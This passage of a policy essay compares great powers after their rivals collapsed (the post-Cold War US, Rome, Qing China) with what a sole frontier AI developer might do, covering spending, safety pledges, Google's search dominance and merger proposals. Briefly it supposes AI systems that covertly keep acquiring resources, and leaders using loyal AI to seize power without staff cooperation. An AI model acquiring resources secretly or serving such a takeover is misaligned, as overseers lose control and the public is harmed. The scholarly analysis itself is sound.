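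### Smaller forces and a larger lead

The United States cut its military after the Cold War, which fits the view that rivalry drives a state to accumulate power. Its active-duty forces shrank from about 2.1 million people in 1989 to about 1.4 million ten years later, and by 2000 its military spending had fallen to about 3 percent of national income. That share then rose to nearly 5 percent in 2010, although no new great power had appeared. The wars in Afghanistan and Iraq account for much of the increase.

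| Period | Share of American national income | Share of world military spending |
|---|---|---|
| 1950–70 | nearly 10 percent | – |
| 2006 | about 4 percent | 46 percent |
| 2025 | 3.1 percent | 33 percent |

The first two rows come from Ikenberry and colleagues, who found an even larger lead in military research. In 2004 the United States spent more than six times as much on it as Germany, Japan, France and Britain put together.

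American military spending fell by 7.5 percent in 2025, mainly because the government approved no new military aid for Ukraine, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026). The rest of the world's spending rose by 9.2 percent. The United States still spent 2.8 times as much as China, down from 3.2 times in 2024.

China's military spending grew by 62 percent between 2016 and 2025 while staying at about 1.7 percent of national income. A state with a fast-growing economy can build up its forces without spending a larger share of its income. Similarly, Michael Beckley writes in a roundtable by Wohlforth, Beckley and colleagues (2015) that the United States pushed other great powers out of the Western Hemisphere in the late nineteenth century while spending only about 1 percent of its income on defence. The share of income spent on defence is therefore a poor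 measure of a state's ambition when its opposition is weak.

The Trump administration asked Congress for a $1.5 trillion Pentagon budget for fiscal year 2027, nearly 50 percent above the current level. *Pentagon Lowers Its Sights on $1.5 Trillion Budget Request* (Rainey, 2026) reports that the money was meant partly to replace weapons used in the war with Iran and partly to pay for new systems, including a missile shield and a new class of battleships. By late October, officials were working on a plan closer to $1.1 trillion. In November, after the Democrats won the midterm elections, *Pete Hegseth's $1.5 trillion Pentagon budget request is DOA* (Rogelberg, 2026) described the larger figure as dead.

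The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* calls even its own smaller plan, of about $1.07 trillion, the largest annual discretionary investment in defence in American history after inflation. The committee also notes that this is only 3.22 percent of national income, well below the Cold War average. It justifies the spending by the threat from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, which it says are increasingly aligned. The return of rivals has made it easier to argue for arming, but Congress has so far not been willing to spend anything like the Cold War share of national income.

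### Why a safer state might fight more

After a rival superpower collapses, a government may shrink its army and still go to war more often. Suppose the government would gain 5 from an intervention and lose 3 in the fighting. The risk that the rival will defend the target adds 4 to the expected loss, so the government stays out. When the rival collapses, that risk disappears and the intervention becomes worthwhile. The collapse also makes a large army less necessary, so the government may cut its forces by a third.

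The political scientist Nuno Monteiro, in *Unrest Assured*, set out to show that a world with one great power is not peaceful. He counted "great-power years", so that ten years with two great powers count as 20, and worked out how many of them included a war between states:

| Period | Great-power years | Years at war | Share at war | New wars per great-power year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1816–1945, several great powers | 791 | 143 | 18 percent | 4.2 percent |
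| 1946–1989, two great powers | 88 | 14 | 16 percent | 3.4 percent |
| 1990–2011, one great power | 22 | 13 | 59 percent | 18.2 percent |

His explanation starts with weak states that dislike the existing order. During the Cold War, such a state could look to one superpower for protection against the other, but afterwards it had nobody to turn to. Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, complained after the 1991 Gulf War that "we don't have a patron anymore". Serbia hoped for Russian help when NATO bombed it in 1999, but Russia eventually pressed it to accept NATO's terms.

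A weak state in this position has a strong reason to get nuclear weapons, and the dominant state has a strong reason to stop it. Neither can easily reassure the other, so the dominant state may attack first. Weak states may also misjudge what the dominant state will tolerate, as Iraq did when it invaded Kuwait. Monteiro thinks such a war can set off others, because the remaining weak states learn from it to arm faster. Two weeks after Baghdad fell in 2003, North Korean officials told the Americans that their country had nuclear weapons.

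Monteiro writes that a dominant state could instead withdraw from the rest of the world, which would keep it out of wars but leave other states to fight among themselves. He expects it to seek dominance first, partly because it inherits alliances from the earlier contest, and to consider withdrawal if the wars become too costly. In his book, the choice depends on the costs of war and the benefits of dominance. For the United States, wars against weak states were fairly cheap and the benefits were large.

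The 59 percent depends heavily on what happened after September 11, 2001, since 11 of the 13 years at war were in 2001 or later. Between 1990 and 2000 the United States was at war in two years out of 11, or 18 percent, the same as the great powers before 1945. The comparison with the Cold War is also uneven. Monteiro counts the American war in Afghanistan through 2011, but the Cold War total of 14 years at war is too low to include both the long Soviet war there and the American wars in Korea and Vietnam, which took up about 13 years. Adding the Soviet war would raise the Cold War figure to about 28 percent.

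Wohlforth (2012) praised Monteiro's theory but called the figures "a very convoluted way to say 'Iraq and Afghanistan'". By his account, the period since 1990 was the most peaceful on record, whether measured by the number of wars, the number of people killed, or the chance that any given state is at war. Over 90 percent of the casualties and costs of American wars in that period came from two campaigns against insurgents, which a theory about relations between states does not easily explain. He thought the lack of a rival "permitted but not dictated" the interventions, and that the United States could become more cautious again, as it had after Korea and Vietnam.

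Both can be right, because they measure different things. The world can become safer for most people while its strongest state fights more. Monteiro's measure is the relevant one for predicting what a dominant agent does, although his numbers overstate how sharp the change was.

Beckley disputed Monteiro's mechanism. During the Cold War, events anywhere could affect the balance between the superpowers, so both often fought minor states over prestige. A state without a rival has less at stake in such conflicts, so his argument implies that intervention should have become rarer once the Cold War ended. He also pointed out that no country had started a new nuclear weapons programme since 1991, and that all the states Monteiro worried about had begun theirs while there were two superpowers.

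US military intervention seems to have become more common after the Cold War. *Unipolarity and the increasing frequency of US military intervention* (Hägerdal, Kushi and Toft, 2025) compares the Cold War with 1990–2019, using a record of every American threat, display or use of force abroad. It finds a significant increase after 1990, even when allowing for the effect of earlier interventions on later ones. *Introducing the Military Intervention Project* (Kushi and Toft, 2023) counts almost 400 interventions since 1776, half of them from 1950 onwards and over a quarter since the Cold War ended. That works out at no more than about 2.5 a year from 1950 to 1990, and around 3.5 a year afterwards. Many of these interventions were far smaller than wars, so Iraq and Afghanistan dominate the count less than they would a count of wars alone.

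The reasons for intervening changed too. Toft told Tufts Now (2023) that since the Cold War the United States had pursued "fewer and lower national interests". Toft and Kushi (2023), in *The Roots of Washington's Addiction to Military Force*, add that its opponents now start a much smaller share of its armed disputes. They suggest that fear of nuclear war held the United States back until the Soviet Union fell. They also blame habit, since many officials believed that intervention had helped win the Cold War and kept using it for new purposes, such as protecting human rights.

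### Rome before and after Carthage

Sallust dated Rome's moral decline from 146 BC, but by then Carthage had not been a serious rival for half a century. Under the peace of 201, it had given up its overseas possessions and all but ten of its warships, and it could not go to war without Rome's permission. Rome soon defeated the other great Mediterranean powers as well, beating Macedon in 197 and again in 168, and the Seleucid kingdom in Asia in 190. If losing rivals changed Rome, the change should have begun well before 146.

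At first Rome was slow to take territory in the east. It withdrew its armies from Greece and Asia after its early victories, and in 168 BC it broke Macedon into four republics instead of annexing it. In 167 BC, after seizing an enormous amount of Macedonian treasure, it stopped collecting direct tax from its own citizens. This shifted some of the cost of Roman power from its citizens to the people it defeated, as Gilpin would have expected.

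Rome annexed Macedonia and Carthage's territory later, in the 140s BC. It inherited the kingdom of Pergamum in 133 and took southern Gaul in the following years. Its largest conquests came decades later, when Pompey reorganised the east in the 60s and Caesar conquered the rest of Gaul in the 50s.

Historians disagree about why Rome expanded. An older school held that Rome fought mostly because it felt threatened, and acquired an empire without planning to. William Harris disputed that view in *War and Imperialism in Republican Rome* (1979), pointing out that Rome went to war almost every year, that its nobles needed military glory to win office, and that conquest made them rich. Arthur Eckstein replied in *Mediterranean Anarchy, Interstate War, and the Rise of Rome* (2006) that Rome's neighbours were just as warlike, because they all lived in a violent system where no state could rely on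 another for protection. He thought Rome won because it was unusually good at turning defeated enemies into allies.

The years after 168 BC help to separate these explanations. If fear of strong neighbours drove the wars, they should have become much rarer. But Rome kept fighting, sometimes against enemies that could not have threatened its survival. This favours Harris for the later period, even if Eckstein is right about the earlier one. By the time of Pompey and Caesar, a Roman commander's most important competitors were other Romans, and he needed victories, money and loyal soldiers to keep up with them.

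Augustus ended that competition when he defeated his last Roman rival in 31 BC. He cut the army from about 60 legions to 28, but he kept conquering for decades, in Spain, the Alps and the Balkans, until a German ambush destroyed three legions in AD 9. The historian Tacitus reports that Augustus left written advice to keep the empire within its existing limits. Later emperors made some large conquests, including Britain and Dacia, but the empire grew much more slowly than it had in the last century of the Republic. A victorious general had become a danger to the emperor, and much of the remaining land looked too poor to be worth taking.

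Rome kept expanding after it defeated its foreign rivals because its leaders still competed with one another, and conquest gave them an advantage. Expansion slowed only some time after one leader had defeated the others.

### Unified China and divided Europe

In *Unified China and Divided Europe* (2018), Chiu Yu Ko, Mark Koyama and Tuan-Hwee Sng argue that China faced one overwhelming threat, from the nomads of the northern steppe, which made a single large state worthwhile. In their account, Europe faced smaller threats from several directions, and no one capital could deal with all of them.

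In one model, a European king has to arm against other kings as well as outsiders, while a Chinese emperor needs only enough soldiers to hold his frontier. The divided region therefore has higher taxes and more soldiers. The historical evidence is broadly consistent with this. In the 1690s France had around 20 million people and an army of more than 300,000, or roughly one soldier for every 60 people. Around 1800, China's Qing dynasty had about 800,000 soldiers for about 300 million people, or one for every 375. It also took far less tax per person than the main European states, and in 1712 the Kangxi emperor promised never to raise the total head tax again.

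This supports the view that rivalry creates much of the drive to accumulate, at least where accumulation means taxes and armies. It also helps explain why China's emperors taxed less than Olson's revenue-maximising ruler would. But Sng offered another reason in an earlier paper. An emperor could not watch tax collectors a thousand miles away, and the more tax he demanded, the more they could steal. Emperors may have kept official taxes low to limit this theft, and peasants often paid unofficial charges as well.

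China under the Qing kept taxes low but still expanded, and came to rule about twice as much territory as the previous dynasty. Much of this growth came from a long struggle with the Dzungars, a Mongol state in Central Asia, which the Qing destroyed in the 1750s. Peter Perdue argues in *China Marches West* (2005) that this struggle had forced the court to improve its supply lines, maps and finances, and that much of this pressure disappeared once the Dzungars were gone. The Qing fought several more wars on their borders but made no comparable conquest.

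The easing off left China vulnerable. Ko and colleagues found that a unified China grew faster in peacetime but suffered worse disasters, because an invader who broke through the one defended frontier could overrun the whole country. In 1839 the threat came by sea from Britain, a potential rival the Qing had barely considered. Philip Hoffman, in *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* (2015), attributes Europe's lead in guns and warships to centuries of fighting among its rulers.

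### Too few winners

Hägerdal and colleagues had hundreds of interventions to study but only one change from two superpowers to one, so anything else that changed around 1990 could have produced the same pattern. Monteiro says the period is too short for a conclusive test. He also excludes empires from his theory, so he would not accept Rome or imperial China as further cases.

The attacks of 2001 are the most obvious other cause, since they came just before most of the fighting. Ideology is another. In *Realism and Restraint*, Mearsheimer (2019) argues that liberal democracies have a strong urge to remake other countries in their own image, and that only a state without great-power rivals is free to act on it. On that account, dominance was necessary for the wars but was not the motive, and a dominant state with different beliefs might not have fought them.

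Leaders matter as well. George W. Bush became president by 537 votes in Florida, and nobody can be sure that his opponent would have invaded Iraq. Precise weapons and, later, armed drones also let the United States use force with fewer casualties of its own, which would have made intervention more tempting even if the Soviet Union had survived. The Loop's *Why regime-change wars return when world order is in transition* proposes that such wars become more common when an existing order weakens, which is almost the opposite of Monteiro's theory. That may fit Ukraine and Iran, but the United States invaded Iraq when its dominance was close to its peak.

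China's rise could provide a second test. *From Unipolarity to Bipolarity* (Toft, 2025) argues that the world is already moving towards two great powers. Toft and Kushi predicted in 2023 that a stronger China would make the United States more cautious about using force. The war with Iran in 2026 counts against that prediction, though one war can't show whether the United States is using force less often. American leaders may also not have changed how they think yet. *The Unipolar Delusion* (Gvalia and Lebanidze, 2026) notes that Secretary of State Marco Rubio has called unipolarity "an anomaly", but argues that Washington still acts as though nobody can challenge it.

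## What an AI developer without rivals would probably do

No AI developer has yet eliminated all its rivals, so nobody has seen what one would do next. The closest evidence is what developers do and promise while they still compete, and what Google did after it came to dominate web search.

### The market in late 2026

Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, offer the strongest models that the public can use. In September, Karpf wrote in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was winning the race. The company had been profitable for two quarters in a row and was preparing to go public. But it still has close rivals, unlike Microsoft in browsers in 2002. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, come from Chinese companies and trail the leaders by only months.

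Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft have spent $1.1 trillion on data centres, chips and power since 2023 and are expected to add $745 billion in 2026 alone, according to Tom's Hardware's *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure* (2026). Their commitments to future spending stood at nearly $2.4 trillion in July (The Next Web, *Big Tech holds nearly $2.4 trillion in spending commitments for AI*). By late October, The Next Web reported, Bloomberg's count for those four companies and Oracle had passed $3 trillion, including leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI. Morgan Stanley also found roughly $3 trillion, but for seven companies and only for commitments that don't appear on their balance sheets, according to Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026). These counts overlap, so they can't be added together.

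The companies that build data centres depend heavily on the companies that train models. OpenAI and Anthropic account for more than $1 trillion of the big cloud providers' roughly $2 trillion in orders, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla*. Google rents computers to Anthropic while competing with it. If OpenAI or Anthropic failed, its suppliers would have a lot of computing power to sell, and the survivor would be the obvious buyer.

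### What developers have promised

OpenAI made the best-known promise in its 2018 charter. If a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". AGI here means systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years.

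This promise in OpenAI's charter applies only if another developer is ahead. If OpenAI kept it, that developer would have one fewer competitor and would also have OpenAI's help. If OpenAI itself won, the charter contains only a general commitment to use its influence for everyone's benefit and not to concentrate power unduly.

OpenAI's promise to step aside may no longer hold. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), a new list that OpenAI's chief executive set out in April, omits it, and Euronews (2026) reported that the company would no longer step aside. The old charter, which contains the promise, was still on OpenAI's website in June. Altman also wrote that he expected periods when OpenAI would have to work with other AGI projects on serious safety problems before going further.

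In an appendix to the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July, Anthropic promises what it would do if it had a significant lead over its competitors. The promise applies if Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic would then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, and would delay development and release until it had one or no longer believed it had a significant lead. A model is highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if automated research has probably doubled the pace of AI progress.

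GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place, whatever other companies did. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. Semafor quotes an executive saying it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". In the new policy, Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The company adds that this situation has not yet arisen.

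Other developers now say similar things about the race. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, in case one became necessary (Fortune, 2026). On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress, and within nine hours Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had endorsed the idea. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes this as a truce between companies that rarely agree.

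The proposal was more limited than the headlines suggested. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to one step on its own, letting outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Limits on speed would need agreement among companies in democracies and then with governments such as China's. He did not propose to stop training models, and he wrote that progress would "still seem fast".

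### Why the promises are weak evidence

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) is named after a game in which each player does better by racing, whatever the others do, although all would prefer that everyone slowed down. If developers are in that position, they can sincerely ask for a joint slowdown, but we can infer little from this about what one of them would do without rivals.

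Suppose that slowing down costs a developer 10 in delayed revenue, and that it values the lower chance of a disaster at 6. If its rival slows down too, the developer also saves 8 that it would have spent on keeping up. It therefore gains 4 from a joint slowdown and campaigns for one. Once the rival is gone, the developer saves the 8 whether or not it slows down. Slowing down would now leave it 4 worse off, so it continues at full speed. A developer that valued the lower risk at 12 would slow down without a rival, but it might earlier have campaigned for a joint slowdown in the same words as the first developer.

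Developers also have reasons to blame their rivals. Blaming them excuses the developers' own speed, and a leader may benefit from rules that preserve the current ranking. Karpf doubts that the industry should regulate itself, even if Amodei's concern is genuine. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise their calls for a slowdown would look like an attempt to capture the regulators.

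A company's sacrifices are better evidence than its statements. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that Anthropic has begun working with the evaluators and has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the record is mixed, since Anthropic has made some good decisions that required sacrifice and failed to make others. Altman said in September that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public this year because it had too much safety work to do. That may be a real sacrifice, though a company might also say this if it had other reasons to wait.

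None of these companies has yet accepted a binding limit on its speed. Seventeen days after the declarations, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight.

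Earlier promises have not lasted well. OpenAI once capped its investors' returns so that it would have no incentive to "capture value without bound", which is close to a promise not to accumulate forever. It gave up the cap when it restructured as a more conventional company. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reports that OpenAI also dropped the word "safely" from its mission. These reversals happened under competition, so they can't show that a developer without rivals would break its word. They still show that companies rewrite promises that become burdensome, and Anthropic's promise to wait would become burdensome exactly when the company had to keep it. Anthropic's board can change the policy after consulting a trust that the company set up to protect its mission, and the company issued five versions of the policy between February and July.

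The condition may also never be met. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether such a scenario applies. A developer that had beaten every American competitor would still have to be sure how advanced laboratories in China were, and it might not be able to see their best work.

### How much of the spending would survive

Some of today's spending clearly comes from competition. "We’re in a game of leapfrog now," an analyst told Fortune (2026) in February. Each new model leads only briefly before another passes it, so a developer that pauses loses customers. This spending has security value, and it should fall when the last rival leaves.

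The winner might not use less computing, however. Suppose two developers each use 100 units, 40 to serve customers and 60 for research, and half of the research only keeps them level with each other. One quits, and customers who need 30 units move to the other. The winner drops 30 units of research and adds 30 to serve its new customers, so it still uses 100 units, even though the industry's total has halved.

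Much of the remaining spending would be useful even without rivals. Altman explains OpenAI's purchases of "huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small" by his belief in universal prosperity, and he doesn't mention competitors. If that is the real reason, OpenAI would keep buying compute if it had no competitors. He has a motive to prefer this explanation to saying that OpenAI fears Anthropic, but people would plausibly buy cheap and capable AI from a monopoly too.

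The replacement effect discourages small improvements the most, so a lone developer would have good reason to skip the upgrades that now appear every few months, but would still have reason to invest in a model that could do work no earlier model could.

Leases would hide a developer's lower demand for data centres for years. Suppose a data centre costs 10 a year to rent for 15 years and 2 a year to run, but is worth only 6 a year once the developer has no rivals. The developer would never sign that lease again, but because it owes the rent either way, it is 4 a year better off running the building than shutting it down. The drop in demand would therefore show at once in its new contracts, but not in the number of chips it has working.

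These obligations also act like the debt that Jensen recommended for companies with too much cash. Meta's free cash flow fell by 91 percent in a year, according to The Next Web, which leaves its managers little to waste. An analyst described investors' complaint to Fortune as "you’re investing all our money". Managers can now answer that they would otherwise lose the race. If the race ended, they could no longer make this argument, and shareholders might get their dividends.

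The main reason to doubt that a developer without rivals would ease off is that its founders may have goals beyond beating competitors. Amodei moved from biology to AI hoping to cure diseases, and he believes AI could cure most major ones within five to ten years. Power may also become attractive in itself. Altman has written that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that "makes people do crazy things", and Amodei, quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), ranks AI companies just after authoritarian governments as a source of risk.

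Potential rivals would remain as well. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start it, and the winner's best researchers could do the same. The large cloud companies have the money and chips to enter or return. As for rivals abroad, Amodei argues that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese ones. If that lead were eight months, a lone American developer could spend eight months on extra testing before it was racing again. Much of AI's current security value may therefore remain after competition within the United States ends.

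Having no rivals would free an AI developer from one antitrust constraint but expose it to others. Competing companies can't freely agree to limit their output, and Amodei says that some useful forms of coordination would need the government's help for legal reasons. A lone developer could slow down without anyone else's agreement. But it would attract regulators, who could stop it from buying newcomers or tying its models to other products. That would make expanding harder, though the Microsoft and Meta cases suggest that regulators act slowly and may lose in court.

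### When the staff are no longer needed

Employees can restrain a company even if it has no competitors, because its leaders need them, but AI labour could end that dependence. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that people who seized power in the past needed many others to cooperate, and that leaders with AI systems loyal to them could do without much of that help. The paper is about takeovers of countries, but its argument also applies inside a company.

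Suppose a project that most people would object to needs 100 employees, and each has a 2 percent chance of refusing or exposing it. The chance that nobody refuses or exposes it is about 13 percent. If AI systems do most of the work and the project needs only five people, that chance rises to about 90 percent. Real employees influence one another, so the true figures would differ, but the smaller project would still have fewer people who might object.

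Employees of an AI developer without rivals would have less leverage even before AI replaced them, because they couldn't leave for a competitor. Recruits would also lose the ability to influence developers by choosing between them. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they rejected which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies then become more interested in it.

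Staff do not always push for caution. When OpenAI's board tried to restrain its chief executive, Sam Altman, by dismissing him in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered them jobs. This pressure brought him back within days. The threat would have been weaker without a rival employer's offer, so the loss of rivals can also strengthen a developer's board.

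Anthropic recommends that the whole industry adopt controls for highly capable models that would stop even a company's chief executive from getting around the rules on use, but it does not commit to following this recommendation alone. Its own plans include keeping records of all critical development work and having AI search them for concerning behaviour by insiders. It also lets staff report violations anonymously. In July it reduced the minimum audience for its unredacted risk reports from all staff with regular clearance to 200 employees, partly because the company was growing and some of the information was sensitive.

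AI systems might also refuse to take part in wrongdoing if developers train them to, but the people who control that training might be the ones the systems would have to refuse.

### Google after it won search

Google is the closest comparison, because a court examined how it used more than a decade of dominance. In *United States v. Google* (2024), Judge Amit Mehta found that Google handled about 80 percent of American searches in 2009 and nearly 90 percent in 2020. Microsoft's Bing, in second place, had about 6 percent.

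Mehta wrote that Google had hired thousands of skilled engineers, innovated consistently, and built the best search engine in the industry. But Google also knew that it didn't have to keep improving. In 2020 it studied the effect of making its search results significantly worse and concluded that it would not lose search revenue. It also raised the price of text advertisements without much fear that advertisers would leave.

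In 2021 Google paid more than $26 billion to Apple, phone makers, browser companies and others, mostly so that their products would use its search engine by default. This was several times its other costs of running search. The payments helped protect Google's position, and they continued even though its nearest rival was tiny, because Apple could have sent its users elsewhere or built its own search engine.

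Google also put its search profits into new fields. It bought the AI company DeepMind in 2014, and in 2017 its researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. But it was OpenAI that turned the transformer into a popular chatbot, in November 2022. Capital spending at Google's parent, Alphabet, rose from about $31 billion that year to about $91 billion in 2025. Demand for cloud computing explains part of the increase, but the arrival of a serious challenger plainly sped Google up. The new competition from AI companies was serious enough that Mehta took it into account when he chose remedies in 2025 and refused to make Google sell its browser.

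An AI monopolist could differ from Google because each task an AI agent performs uses a noticeable amount of computing, while an extra search costs Google very little. A lone AI developer would have to keep adding computers to serve more customers, so its stock of them would probably grow much faster than a lone search engine's, even if the developer cared no more about growth.

### If the last rival left

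Imagine that two American developers are left at the frontier, and one of them stops training new models and sells its computers. The best Chinese developer is a year behind. Regulators are watching, but have not acted. The four views of dominance then predict roughly the following for the survivor's first year:

| View | New computing contracts | Prices | Acquisitions | Safety work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
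| Rivalry creates the drive | Fall, though old leases keep the total up | Rise | Few | Longer testing |
| Rivals hold the drive back | Continue, on better terms | Rise | The loser's staff and data centres | Fewer delays to projects that leaders want |
| Goals create the drive | Continue | Depend on the goal | Whatever serves the goal | More if leaders fear a disaster |
| Encompassing interest | Follow customers' needs | Rise, but leave customers room to grow | Few | More, to protect future income |

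After five years, most leases from the race have ended or come up for renewal, and the views differ more:

| View | New computing contracts | Prices | Acquisitions | Safety work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivalry creates the drive | Follow demand, and jump if a challenger gets close | High until a challenger appears | Possible challengers | Slack, unless the law demands it |
| Rivals hold the drive back | Spread into new industries | High | Unrelated businesses | Weak, because few people can object |
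| Goals create the drive | Still growing | Low if the goal is wide use, high if it needs money | Chip makers, power plants or laboratories | As in the first year, unless goals change |
| Encompassing interest | Grow with the economy | Steady | Few in customers' own industries | Steady while the developer needs customers |

Safety work is the hardest to predict. A developer without rivals would have time to test its models properly, and more reason to, because a disaster would hurt the income of the whole industry, which it would now own. But Amodei describes a "race to the top", in which customers and recruits compare companies and push all of them towards better practices. They would have nothing to compare a lone developer with. His critics think this race does less good than he believes. If he is right, careful testing might improve at first and then decline as people stopped asking for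 more.

In the first year, the developer would most likely raise prices, release fewer small upgrades, do some extra testing and buy the loser's computers at a low price. Total computing would probably stay high, judging by Google's record and the long leases. The developer's behavior in the fifth year would depend much more on who is in charge. A founder with an unfinished goal would probably keep building, while hired managers answering to shareholders might let costs rise and pay out the remaining profit. In both cases, the developer would probably keep spending to hold off potential rivals, as Google did.

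The most informative evidence would be how the developer's research spending changes with the distance of its nearest challenger. If rivalry creates the drive to accumulate, new contracts for training should fall when the last American rival leaves and rise again if the Chinese developer closes the gap from twelve months to three. If the drive comes from goals, those contracts should hardly change in either case. Purchases of businesses unrelated to AI would suggest that nobody can restrain the managers. The encompassing-interest view would be tested when the developer's AI could do its customers' work without them. If the developer still sold them its best models, it would be profiting from their growth. If it kept those models for itself and entered their industries, it would have found that more profitable than taking a share of their income.

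## What follows for governing AI

A government has reason to end the AI race early, even if that creates a monopoly, if it expects the last remaining developer to accumulate less aggressively, but it has reason to keep several developers competing if it expects the winner to expand. Since nobody can be sure which will happen, the choice also depends on how badly each policy fails if its assumption is wrong.

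| Policy | What has to be true of the winner | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Merge developers into one project | It eases off when nobody is racing it | It takes more, and few outsiders can stop it |
| Keep several developers alive | It would take more without rivals | The race goes on for little benefit |
| Get promises in advance | It values its word or fears the courts | It breaks the promise when the bill arrives |
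| Limit computing or capability by law | The state can still enforce laws against it | It evades the limits or has them changed |
| Give AI systems limited goals and make acquisition costly | Training produces the intended goals | The system keeps acquiring, perhaps secretly |

### A model of a careless race

The usual argument for merging is that developers in a race neglect safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this as a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of skill and chooses a level of care between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of skill minus care wins. The probability that its AI works equals its level of care, and an AI that doesn't work causes a disaster.

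A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. Its *enmity* is how much it minds losing to a rival. With an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, and with an enmity of 0 the team doesn't care who wins.

A team that takes slightly less care is more likely to win, but its AI is also more likely to fail if it does. If no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, these effects balance when care equals μ/(en). Here n is the number of teams, e is their enmity and μ is the highest possible skill. Teams take full care if the result is 1 or more. When μ is 1, dropping all precautions helps a team as much as the largest possible advantage in skill, and the chance of disaster is:

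| Teams | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 percent | 0 |
| 5 | 80 percent | 60 percent |

Going from five teams to two lowers the risk a lot, but so does reducing the hostility between two teams. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge, and they also suggest building trust and sharing discoveries, which would leave several teams in place.

In some cases, more teams make the race safer. If each team knows only its own skill, the unskilled ones take the most risks, but they are less likely to win against many rivals. With a μ of 6 and an enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 2.1 percent for two teams and 0.5 percent for five. Knowing more about rivals can raise the risk. For two teams with a μ and an enmity of 1, making everyone's skill public raises it from 50 to 67 percent. This counts against policies that require developers to disclose how capable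 their models are.

The model can't show whether a lone developer would be careful, because it assumes that carelessness helps a team only by helping it beat somebody. A team with no rivals would therefore take every precaution. In terms of the five-term sum, the model gives speed only security value. A real developer might also hurry because it wants revenue or a cure for cancer. The model also ends when somebody builds the AI, so it doesn't cover the period when a dominant agent would be a problem.

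### One Western project, or an international one

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, published Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* in 2024. The paper considers what a single project, formed by merging the Western ones, might do with its power. Hadshar and Davidson are very unsure, but their best guess is that the merger would do more harm than good.

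They expect a merger to reduce racing among Western developers, perhaps only slightly. Regulation could slow separate developers too, and competitors have reasons to examine each other's systems and publish safety research. A merger could either reduce or increase racing with China. With all the West's chips, one project might build a longer lead, which would give it time to pause. But China might merge its own projects in response and try harder to steal the West's models. Stopping a project founded to beat China would also be politically difficult. In September, President Trump said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

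Their main objection to a merger is that it would concentrate power. Fewer people outside the merged project would have both the expertise to notice misconduct and a reason to expose it. The project would no longer need to sell its best models to keep up with competitors, so everyone else would have weaker AI. It would also work closely with the US government, leaving fewer independent centres of power.

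The project's founders could write rules against all this, such as a ban on political lobbying or a requirement to let many companies sell access to its models. Hadshar and Davidson reply that such rules would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival", and ask what would stop a very powerful project from ignoring them. They suggest limiting the project to the first stage of training and to safety testing, after which private companies would adapt the models and sell them. They also suggest keeping several projects but requiring each to get approval from a central body before training a much more capable system.

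Including more governments in an AGI project might help. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) examines how desirable a joint project between governments would be and what form would be best. One model it discusses is Intelsat, the international organisation that ran communications satellites from the 1960s. A project based on this model would treat AGI as commercial infrastructure rather than as a weapon or a science project. But Forethought's *AGI and World Government* warns that if AI starts improving fast enough, the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government. The member governments could restrain such a project only while it still needed something from them, such as chips, money or territory.

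### How sure one would have to be

The best argument for consolidation is that every separate project is another chance to build something disastrous. If five projects each have an independent 5 percent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 23 percent. A single project could also stop when it found a problem, without waiting for anyone else to agree.

The best argument against merging AI developers into a single project is that the merger may be irreversible, because a government may be unable to split up a project that has become more powerful than the government. Since the government can still merge the developers later, this is a reason to wait, unless the race between them is likely to cause a disaster first.

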